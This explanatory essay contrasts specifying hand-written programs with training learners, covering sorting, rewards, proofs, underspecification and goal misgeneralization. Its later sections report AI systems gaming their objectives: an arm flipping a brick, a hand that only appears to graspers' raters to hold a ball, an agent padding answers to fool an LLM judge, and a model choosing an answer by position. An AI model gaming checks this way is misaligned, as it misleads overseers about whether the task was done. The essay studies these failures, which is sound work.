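# Specifying behaviour for hand-written programs and for learned systems, and how heuristics limit what a learner finds

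## What do you specify when you write a program, and what when you train a learner?

A specification is whatever a designer states or builds to convey what a computer system should do. Someone who writes a program by hand specifies it as code, a sequence of instructions, choosing every step. In machine learning, the designer instead chooses a way to score candidate programs, supplies data or a simulated world to score them on, and runs a training procedure, the *learner*, which searches for a program with a good score. The program it finds is the *learned system*. Today this is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *intended behaviour* is what the designer really wants, written down or not, and both hand-written programs and learned systems can fail to match it.

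People train a system mostly when they cannot write it by hand. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe two such situations. Most people can read handwriting but cannot say how they do it, so they can supply examples of correct answers but not an algorithm. Hardly anyone knows how to play master-level chess or control a national power grid well, but people can still score an attempt. Sorting a list of numbers fits neither situation. Any programmer can write the steps and anyone can check the answer, so sorting is a clean case for comparing writing a program with training a learner.

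### Sorting a list both ways

A programmer who wants a list in ascending order might write a bubble sort, which goes through the list, compares each number with its neighbour, swaps the two if they are in the wrong order, and repeats until a whole pass needs no swap. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) compares a bubble sort, which can be written by hand in 11 statements of a small instruction set, with sorting programs that a computer evolved from the same instructions. The computer started with a random collection of programs and evolved them until one worked. Evolution worked better when each program had room for 25 statements, and the number of generations it took varied from run to run.

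The score for each evolved program used the difference between the number the program put at each position in the list and the number that belongs there, so a perfect sort has a distance of zero. The score doesn't specify any steps, such as comparing neighbours or swapping numbers, so the search has to find them.

The choice of score matters, as a second sorting case shows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, describes how MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg. This tool repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them until they pass a set of tests. In this case the program was a sorting routine that sometimes failed to sort, and the tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the routine always return an empty list, which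 passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

Write the input as $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the output as $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The tests amounted to one condition:

$$y_i \le y_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } m-1.$$

An empty output has $m = 0$, so the condition holds because there are no neighbours to compare. The tests lacked a second condition, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing exactly as often as before. Weaker conditions would still accept wrong outputs. If the output only has to have the right length, a row of zeros passes. If it must also contain every number from the input and no others, the output 1, 1, 3 still passes for the input 3, 1, 3.

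The programmer who writes a bubble sort never has to think about any of this. She knows what people use sorted lists for, and an empty one is no use to them. Her method also takes care of the condition without her noticing, since a swap only exchanges two numbers and can never lose one. Lehman and colleagues put the GenProg result down to tests that people had written with human coders in mind. Such tests assume an author who already understands the job and might slip. (They add that GenProg is often successful, so the anecdote is no guide to how frequently repairs go wrong.)

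The remedy is to compare the output with the right answer, as the 2011 experiment did. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, did the same with AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that builds sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. They ran each candidate on a set of test sequences and compared its output with the expected output, so a candidate that returned an empty list would fail. This check requires someone to have the right answers already. Any existing sorting routine can supply them, and Mankowitz and colleagues were looking for a faster way to produce the same answers.

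AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and its routine for five has 42, compared with 46. For four numbers, it only matched the human length of 28. The routines are now part of a standard C++ library with several million users. One saving came from a step where the human design computed the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step had already guaranteed that B was no larger than C, so taking the smaller of A and B gives the same result with one fewer instruction. Nobody had specified that shortcut or the empty list. Both came from a search that was free to return anything that scored well.

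### The parts of a learner's specification

A learner's specification therefore includes more than a statement of the goal. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines it as everything the designer provides for training, since a mistake in any of it can produce unwanted behaviour. Four parts cover most cases.

| Part | What the designer decides | AlphaDev, sorting three numbers |
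|---|---|---|
| Objective | Which of two candidates counts as better | Agreement with the expected output, plus a penalty for length |
| Data or environment | What candidates face during training | Test sequences of three elements, in a game where each move adds one instruction |
| Set of programs searched | What the learner could return at all | Sequences of instructions from a subset of one processor family's language |
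| Search procedure | How the learner gets from one candidate to the next | A tree search that a neural network guides, with the network learning from earlier games |

The objective is often a stand-in for what the designer wants. Mankowitz and colleagues wanted fast routines. For lists of fixed length, they could simply penalise long routines, because running time in that case correlates with the number of instructions. Routines for lists of varying length contain branches, so a shorter routine is not always faster, and for those the team measured actual running times on 100 machines.

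When the designer has examples of correct answers, the objective is usually an average error. This is *supervised learning*. Given $N$ inputs $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$, the learner looks through a set of candidate functions for the $h$ with the smallest value of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, h(x_i)\big),$$

where $L$, the loss, measures how far one answer is off. As Barto and Dietterich point out, the designer picks the set of candidates in the hope that it contains a good one, and a candidate with no error on the examples may still do badly on new inputs. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, call the task of a learner typically under-specified for this reason. Ideally the examples would be varied enough to rule out every program except those that work as intended. In practice many different programs fit the same data, and the remaining parts of the specification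 decide among them, whether or not the designer gave them much thought.

The search procedure itself seems to affect how a learned system behaves, although Enni and Assent treat it as only a matter of efficiency. Kenton and colleagues cite a result about two standard training algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, in a setting where a person sometimes interrupts the system and overrides its action. Q-learning settles on behaviour that ignores the possibility of interruption, and SARSA does not. A designer who wanted one behaviour but picked the algorithm that produces the other would have misspecified the system, even with a good objective.

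### Rewards, policies and returns

Q-learning, SARSA and AlphaDev belong to *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning for tasks where the designer can score behaviour but has no correct answers for the learner to copy. The standard vocabulary comes from the field's main textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), especially its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

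Time runs in steps. At each step $t$ the system, or *agent*, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. One step later it receives a *reward*, a single number $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner seeks the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the total of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

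$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and as it approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Even the discount factor is part of what the designer specifies. In one of the chapter's exercises, a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting. After some training, the robot stops improving. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both give a return of 1, so the designer hasn't specified that the robot should escape quickly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, escaping on the tenth step gives a return of about 0.39 and escaping on the twentieth about 0.14, so the robot gets a higher return for escaping sooner. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze has a similar effect.

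### From writing steps to checking results

The best-known account of the difference between programming and training is AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *Software 2.0* (2017), which treats both as ways of choosing a program from the space of all possible programs. A programmer who writes code by hand specifies one point in that space, line by line. Someone who trains a neural network specifies a goal and a rough skeleton of the program, which limits the search to a region of the space, and optimisation then finds a program in that region that works. When a learned system fails on a rare case, its developers add labelled examples of that case and train it again, whereas a programmer would edit the code. Karpathy also wrote that people would often have to choose between a model with 90% accuracy that they understand and one with 99% accuracy that they don't.

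Eight years later, in *Verifiability*, he used the contrast to predict which jobs computers would take over. Hand-written software automates what people can specify, meaning tasks whose rules someone can write out, such as bookkeeping, while learned software automates what people can verify. For training to work well, a learner must be able to restart the task, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. AI has progressed quickly in mathematics and programming, which meet these conditions. For tasks that don't, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills carry over from elsewhere. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach summarises a 2026 talk in which Karpathy expected everything to become automatable eventually, with verifiability mainly determining the order.

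This account describes well where training makes progress, but it makes verifying sound more different from specifying than it is. The sorting tests at Lincoln Labs were a *verifier*, an automatic check that decides whether an answer counts as correct. They were repeatable and rewarded every attempt, but they also accepted an empty list as correct. A verifier is a specification, and often an incomplete one. The designer no longer has to say how to do the task, but still has to define what counts as doing it, precisely enough to rule out unwanted results.

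### What the designer wants, what the designer builds, what the system does

In 2018 two DeepMind researchers, Ortega and Maini, distinguished three kinds of specification to show where specifying behaviour can go wrong. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants: the mug in its new place, within a certain time, with nothing broken. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This formula has no term for cracking the mug. The *revealed specification* is how the robot behaves in practice.

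The fault at Lincoln Labs was entirely in how the design differed from the ideal. The repaired routine did exactly what the tests required. This is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. But a learned system can also depart from a correct design. DeepMind (2022) describes systems that trained on a correct specification and then, in new situations, competently pursued some other goal. The training had not distinguished the two goals, so it could have produced a system that pursued either.

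Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, notes that the gap between ideal and revealed specifications is not unique to machine learning, or even to software. When a person writes the code, though, the code is the design, and the machine executes it as written. The result can still be surprising, because nobody can tell what many programs will do without running them. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, observes that hand-written and learned programs execute in much the same way, as long sequences of instructions. But someone knows, or once knew, why each line of ordinary code is there, whereas explaining a single weight in a network would require going back through the entire training run. This is one reason why proofs and tests serve such different purposes for the two kinds of program.

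### Heuristics and objectives

Designers usually build in some knowledge of how people do the task instead of leaving everything to the search. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb about how to do a task, whereas an objective defines what to achieve. In chess, the objective is to win, and one heuristic is to capture the opponent's pieces and hold the centre of the board, which helps most of the time.

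In their chapter on rewards, Sutton and Barto say that the reward should specify what the learner should achieve, not how. A chess program should receive reward only for winning, because one that also earns reward for captures might learn to take pieces even when this loses the game. Knowledge about how to play is better supplied elsewhere, such as in the initial policy.

Heuristics also enter the other parts of a specification, sometimes without anyone recognising them as heuristics. The same chapter describes a robot that collects empty cans and can search, wait or go back to recharge. Recharging with a full battery always seems foolish, so the designer removes that option. The learner then has less to try, but it can never discover an occasion when recharging early would have helped. In Enni and Assent's example, an image classifier trains on mirrored copies of its photographs, because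 people know that a reflection doesn't change the kind of object in a picture. Doing this with printed letters would be a mistake, since a mirrored b is a d.

You cannot always tell from a reward function whether a term is part of the objective or a heuristic, because the code can be the same either way. Sutton and Barto suggest a small penalty for jerky motion in a robot arm that picks things up and puts them down. If the owner wants smooth movement for its own sake, the penalty is part of the objective. If the designer added it only because they believe smooth arms drop fewer things, it is a heuristic. In that case, a jerky arm that never dropped anything would be a better solution, but the penalty would lower its reward.

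### Where the two methods overlap

Plenty of hand-written software searches too. A programmer writing a route planner specifies what to minimise, such as travel time, and a procedure for finding the best route, but not the route itself. If she forgets that lorries cannot pass under low bridges, the planner will send them there, for the same reason that GenProg returned an empty list. Mankowitz and colleagues mention decades of earlier work in which researchers searched for whole programs by enumeration or random changes, without a neural network.

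Learned systems now write a good deal of ordinary code. Karpathy wrote roughly 80% of his own code in November 2025 and by December was delegating 80% to AI agents, according to Analytics Drift's *Karpathy Declares Vibe Coding Obsolete, Introduces Agentic Engineering*. This is one programmer's estimate of his own habits, but the arrangement it describes fits neither half of his 2017 contrast, because a person states the intention in English and a trained model produces instructions that a programmer can read. AlphaDev's sorting routines are a purer example, since no person chose the lines, yet anyone who knows the instruction set can follow them. Such code can still miss the intention, just as a network's weights can, if the check that selected it was incomplete.

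## How can a written program and a learned one be checked against what was wanted?

Checking a program requires both *verification*, which is checking that it meets its specification, and *validation*, which is checking that the specification matches the intended behaviour. GenProg's repaired sorting routine passed verification by returning an empty list, which met every test, but it failed validation because nobody wanted an empty list. Programmers can verify hand-written code with a mathematical proof, but they can't do this for most learned systems, largely because nobody knows how to write down the statement to be proved.

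### Proofs and tests for ordinary code

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published what became the standard way to prove a program correct. The programmer writes a *precondition* $P$, which must hold before the program $C$ runs, and a *postcondition* $Q$, which must hold when it finishes. Hoare's notation $\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$ means that if $P$ holds when $C$ starts, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ holds.

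Take a program that finds the highest of $n$ exam marks $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each between 0 and 100. It starts with $m = x_1$ and $i = 1$. While $i$ is less than $n$, it raises $i$ by one and, if $x_i$ is greater than $m$, sets $m$ to $x_i$. The precondition is that there is at least one mark. The postcondition is

$$m \ge x_j \ \text{ for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad m = x_j \ \text{ for some } j.$$

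The proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that $m$ is the highest of the first $i$ marks. This is true at the start, when the program has read only one mark. If it is true before a pass, it is also true after it, because the pass reads one more mark and replaces $m$ only if the new mark is higher. Since $i$ goes up by one each time, it eventually reaches $n$ and the loop stops. At that point, $m$ is the highest of all the marks. The proof covers every possible list, including those that are never tested.

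The second half of the postcondition is easy to forget. Without it, a program that always returns 100 could be proved correct with no mistake in the proof. A proof checks the program against the postcondition as written, so it cannot show that the postcondition is too weak.

A test is a postcondition for a single input. For example, given the marks 52, 71 and 64, the program should return 71. A program that always returns the second mark passes this test. More tests would rule it out, but no finite number of tests rules out every wrong program. Tests can also be too strict. Suppose the program should return the position of the highest mark, and two students tie on 71. Either position is correct, but a tester who copies the expected output from their own solution will reject any program that picks the other student. Using such tests to measure how well a person or an AI system writes code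 gives too low a score, and using them as the reward during training steers the learner away from correct programs.

### Why proofs are hard to get for a learned system

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The verifier outputs yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. Chip designers use such tools routinely, and software engineers use them to find bugs and security holes. A learned component makes all three inputs harder to supply.

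When engineers verify ordinary code, the program itself serves as the model of the system, and their main work is removing irrelevant detail until the proof is manageable. They can inspect a network's weights just as openly, but there are thousands or millions of them, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which details are irrelevant. If the network keeps learning after release, engineers also have to redo the verification as it changes.

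A device driver's environment is a well-defined interface, but for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. To be safe, verifiers often allow for more behaviour than could really occur, but Seshia and colleagues expect that in traffic this would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

The property is the hardest input to supply. For example, a self-driving car's pedestrian detector should output "yes" exactly when the image contains a pedestrian. A proof needs this postcondition written as a condition on the pixel values, and an image with a million pixels is a list of three million numbers. The condition would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a parked van, but exclude a man pictured on a billboard. Nobody can write such a condition, and anyone who could write it in a form that a computer can evaluate would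 already have a pedestrian detector and wouldn't need to train one.

Engineers can still state and prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image's pixels never change the answer. This property matters because researchers have found that some changes too slight for people to see can make a classifier give the wrong label. But proving it doesn't show that a detector is accurate, since one that answers "no" to every image also has this property.

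The designer supplies a set of labelled images in place of the missing condition. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, distinguishes three ways in which the trained function can differ from the one the designer wanted. The set of candidate functions may not contain the wanted one. The training examples are only a sample, so the candidate that fits them best may not be the best overall. And the search may stop before it finds even that candidate. None of these involves a wrong line of code.

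### Specifying the car instead of the detector

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole system to work around the missing condition. "While moving, the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state precisely without mentioning pixels or learning. For the detector itself, they would accept a rough specification, inferred from examples of its behaviour and used only for testing.

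This gives engineers something they can try to prove, but the detector can still make errors. The car monitors its distance only through its own sensors, so if they all miss a child, it will register a safe distance. A proof about real distances would have to assume that the sensors miss nothing important, which amounts to the missing pedestrian specification. The proof also depends on assumptions about other road users. Seshia and colleagues want designers to work out which assumptions are needed and have the car check them as it drives. The researchers had managed this only in simple cases.

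The designer also has to validate the specification by checking that it describes what was wanted. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies a requirement to keep its distance, so the designer needs a second requirement that the car reach its destination, and has to decide what happens when the two conflict.

### Requirements that no reward can express

Seshia and colleagues point out that formal methods and machine learning express requirements differently. A logical requirement, such as that a car keep a minimum distance from others, is either met or not, whereas a learner adds up numerical rewards. If the designer gives 1 point for each kilometre and takes away 10 each time the car comes too close, the learner still gains by coming too close once if that lets the car drive more than ten extra kilometres. A larger penalty raises the number of extra kilometres needed but doesn't prohibit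 coming too close. One partial remedy is a logic that measures how well a requirement is met, for example by how many metres the car exceeds the minimum distance.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some tasks, no reward function of the usual kind can express what is wanted. Such a function depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one.

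Their simplest example of real interest has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Picture a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses button A or button B in each. It may press A in the first room and B in the second, or the other way round, but must not press the same button in both. Since each reward depends only on the room and the button, the return of a policy is a sum of two separate parts,

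$$V(a, b) = f(a) + g(b),$$

where $a$ is the button it presses in the first room and $b$ the button in the second. Adding up the two acceptable policies gives

$$V(A,B) + V(B,A) = f(A) + g(B) + f(B) + g(A) = V(A,A) + V(B,B).$$

Whatever rewards the designer picks, the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so some unacceptable policy will do at least as well as an acceptable one. Even an ordinary instruction like "pick any direction and keep going that way" has the same problem if the state records only the robot's position on a grid.

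Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare, at least in small artificial worlds. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, and found some of these tasks in nearly every setting. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function when one exists and reports when none does. The algorithm needs a full description of the environment, which matters because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

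The robot's problem disappears if its state includes the last button it pressed, because the designer can then reward it for pressing the other one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes this reply, citing follow-up work in which Abel and others resolve the counterexample with a richer state. It also shows that another of the 2021 counterexamples relies on an odd preference between two policies that differ only in a state the system never reaches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to express certain orderings of policies. The reply seems right for the two rooms, but it means that the designer can't treat the reward as the whole specification of the task, because the tasks a reward can convey depend on what the system observes and remembers.

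### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Without a proof, developers usually check a learned system by setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring how well the system does on it. This *held-out test* shows whether what the system learned carries over to new examples from the same source, but it reveals much less about what the system will do with examples from other sources.

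D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. To see how much such models differ, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the starting weights. On the standard held-out test, the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated one.

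A larger classifier, first trained on a far bigger collection of images, scored 86.2% on the ordinary test and was much more accurate on damaged images. Scores still varied among its 30 copies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Scale raised the average score, but the same training procedure could still return a better or worse model.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last training stage. The models' accuracy varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. In two of the models, the relationship between confidence and actual disease was nearly the same for all four familiar camera types, but it differed clearly between them for the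 new type. A hospital that looked only at the held-out scores would have had no reason to prefer one of these two models to the other.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with a simpler fault in the data. The paper describes another group's work on a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did help to predict the diagnosis in those photographs, so any model with the best possible score would have used it, and removing the flaw means accepting a lower score. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that behaves well may score just as highly as one that doesn't, so the designer can't use the held-out test to tell them apart. In that case, the designer can ask for better behaviour without giving up accuracy.

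Developers can use *stress tests* to check whether a learned system does what they wanted. They might compare its accuracy across groups of patients, use a different camera, or change a detail of an input that should make no difference. Each test adds a condition to the specification, but developers can only test for conditions they have thought of.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of systems that skilfully pursue the wrong goal although their reward is correct. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for the coin. During training, the computer kept generating new levels, but the coin was always at the far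 right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained system still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour, so the reward did not distinguish them. Once the coin moved, the system scored low on the designer's own measure, which was correct, so this isn't specification gaming.

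The character's behaviour could be explained by "go to the wall" as well as by "go right", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the network's estimate of future reward, which guides the policy during training, was highest just before the wall. One training run had therefore produced a policy that went right and a reward estimate that favoured the wall, two different stand-ins for the coin in the same system.

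Someone glancing at the scores could easily mistake this for partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained system got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random. A program that moved right, jumping or ducking at random, got it in 55.50% by bumping into it. They reached 71.70% with a method that produces two candidate goals and has a person choose between pictures of them. That method belongs to the company that employed most of the paper's first and last authors. It also had extra training on the new levels, without rewards, so its score isn't directly comparable with the standard system's.

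The more direct remedy is to vary the training levels so that the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a system trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained a system to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept using the location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

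Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from a stand-in. A policy that follows the stand-in loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce the policy with the wrong goal. In their experiments, standard training needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of all training levels in two games and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that worked for CoinRun isn't a general rule.

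Their alternative is to train on the levels where the current policy $\pi$ does worst compared with what is possible. For a level $\theta$, this shortfall, or *regret*, is

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, so the procedure chooses those levels more often. In theory, a policy whose worst regret is close to the minimum can't lose much reward by pursuing the wrong goal on any level the procedure could have chosen. The most advanced version worked at every nonzero share of these levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one in 100,000. But that version calculated the best possible score for each level exactly, which is rarely feasible outside a small game. When it had to estimate the score from experience, it did worse than standard training in one of the three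 games. The method also needs someone to provide a reward that is correct in the unusual levels and a way to generate them.

Predicting which goal a system will learn is harder still. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 systems to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Most of the systems were trained in two stages, first to find one object and then to find another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. A simple mathematical model predicted many of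 these preferences well using only the training history. This is encouraging, although the mazes were only eight squares wide and the goals varied only in shape and colour.

Language models can pick up stand-ins in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was in position A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but the model learned to choose the position. The study also measures how often the model's written reasoning supports the correct answer while its final choice is still A, a fault that someone checking only the reasoning would miss.

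### When a learned system writes code with a proof

Proofs are still possible when a learned system writes ordinary code. A language model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a given postcondition, and a *proof checker*, a separate program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, can accept or reject the proof. If the checker is sound, it rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to verify the network or know how it arrived at the program or what goal it acquired in training.

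A person reviewing the result should then spend less time on the code and more on whether the postcondition leaves anything out. If the postcondition only requires a number at least as large as every exam mark, a model could supply a program that always returns 100, with a valid proof. If the model also translates an English request into the postcondition, somebody has to check the translation. No proof can do this, since the English request has no formal meaning to compare the postcondition with. Seshia and colleagues note that good formal specifications are hard to write even in fields where verification has long been successful.

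For many tasks there is no postcondition to write. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found subtle errors that only he would have noticed. Some of the sources it cited didn't support its claims. The facts of his life are checkable in principle, but an automatic checker would have to ask him. The article suggests that building such checks may be harder than training the models. Pedestrian detection can't be proved correct for a similar reason. A model could write a detector as readable code, but a proof would still need the condition on three million numbers that nobody can supply.

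## Why does a learner satisfy its objective and miss the intention?

GenProg's empty list was specification gaming, since it satisfied the tests but not the intention behind them. Many researchers call this *reward hacking*, and those who study AI systems that write code often call it cheating. A system with a misgeneralised goal, such as the CoinRun character that ran past its coin, scores badly on the designer's measure, while one that games its specification scores well. The designer may therefore not notice the problem until someone looks at the system's behaviour.

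### The robot arm that flipped a brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack didn't work, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks and so has no rewards to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for progress. In the published version, the arm receives 0.125 when its fingers are around the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. They treated height as a sign of grasping, assuming the brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

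While designing these rewards, the team at one point calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain why this worked. The reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face at times when the arm wasn't touching the brick. If $z$ is the height of that face above the table and $b$ is the height of the brick, then for a brick lying on the table

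$$z = 0 \ \text{ when it is upright}, \qquad z = b \ \text{ when it is upside down}.$$

Turning the brick over therefore raised the bottom face as much as lifting the brick by its own height, and it was much easier to do. (Krakovna and colleagues present the height as the whole objective. In Popov and colleagues' account it was only the reward for grasping, one of several.)

Krakovna and colleagues name two conditions that the reward left out, both easy to write once somebody has thought of them. The brick's top face should be above its bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the other brick. The first condition alone would have stopped the flip. The arm already had to let go of the brick to earn this reward, so adding both conditions would have come close to describing a stack, although the arm would still have earned some reward if the brick balanced briefly and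 then fell off.

Even a complete description of a stack wouldn't have fixed everything. With one set of rewards, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. With another, it kept holding the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues found these faults in simulation, where failures do little harm, and their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

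### Every omitted condition is a freedom

A learner returns the highest-scoring policy it can find. Ideally, this is

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies it searches and $R(\pi)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in the training environment. The designer's intention affects the result only through what the designer has built. Suppose the designer wants five conditions to hold and $R$ checks three of them. Every policy that meets those three gets full marks, whatever it does about the other two. Meeting the other two usually takes extra work, so the search is likely to come across a policy that ignores them first. Grasping the brick required precise control of three fingers, whereas flipping it did not.

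A programmer writing the arm's control program by hand might have it move the fingers to the brick, close them, raise the arm, move it over the other brick, lower it, and open the fingers. None of these steps turns the brick over, so, like someone writing a bubble sort, she never has to think of the missing condition. A colleague writing the program for her wouldn't need to ask which way up the brick should be, because they both know what stacked bricks look like. Her written goal could be as incomplete as the robot's reward and the program would still work, because she chooses the steps from her understanding of the task and hardly uses the written goal.

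The omission can also be in the environment. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Its designer had assumed that the simulator's physics would make this impossible. They point out that designers rarely make such assumptions deliberately and usually have not thought of the details at all. Another learner drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. A third placed a simulated hand so that it only appeared to human raters to be grasping a ball.

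People who build tests for coding systems now try to write down the missing conditions in advance. In one task from *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, the system writes software to lay out web pages. One display setting is correct for most elements on a page, so a program that always output that setting would score well if the test gave credit for each correct value. The test therefore gives credit only when all of an element's values are right. In another task, the system writes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of the programs it has to run are supposed to stop with an error, so that an interpreter that ignores errors will fail. A human programmer would hardly think of taking either shortcut, so an ordinary test suite might not rule them out.

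Sometimes the designers discover the omission only during training. *Gaia2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a second language model judged part of the agent's work. On tasks that needed only one written answer, the agent learned to fill the answer with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong answers. The researchers stopped this by adding a general check on style, but they had to see the exploit before they knew which check to add.

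### Is Move 37 the same kind of thing?

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to look at specification gaming. Someone developing a learning algorithm wants to know how well it can find high-scoring policies. If it finds a loophole in an Atari game, that is a good sign, because it has found a new way to achieve the objective. Someone who wants bricks stacked has no use for a policy that flips one instead, however ingenious. Both people can agree on what happened, that the algorithm worked, and that the reward was wrong.

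A search that can find loopholes can also find solutions that people welcome. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick, with solutions to a correct specification at one end and solutions to an incorrect one at the other. They add that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

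This claim is strong, but it is hard to refute from the behaviour alone. Move 37 and the brick flip were both surprising, and both satisfied the objective. Neither broke a rule, since Move 37 was legal and ordinary physics allows a brick to be turned over. The flip avoided the hard part of the task, but so did AlphaDev's sorting shortcut, which saved an instruction and is now in a standard library.

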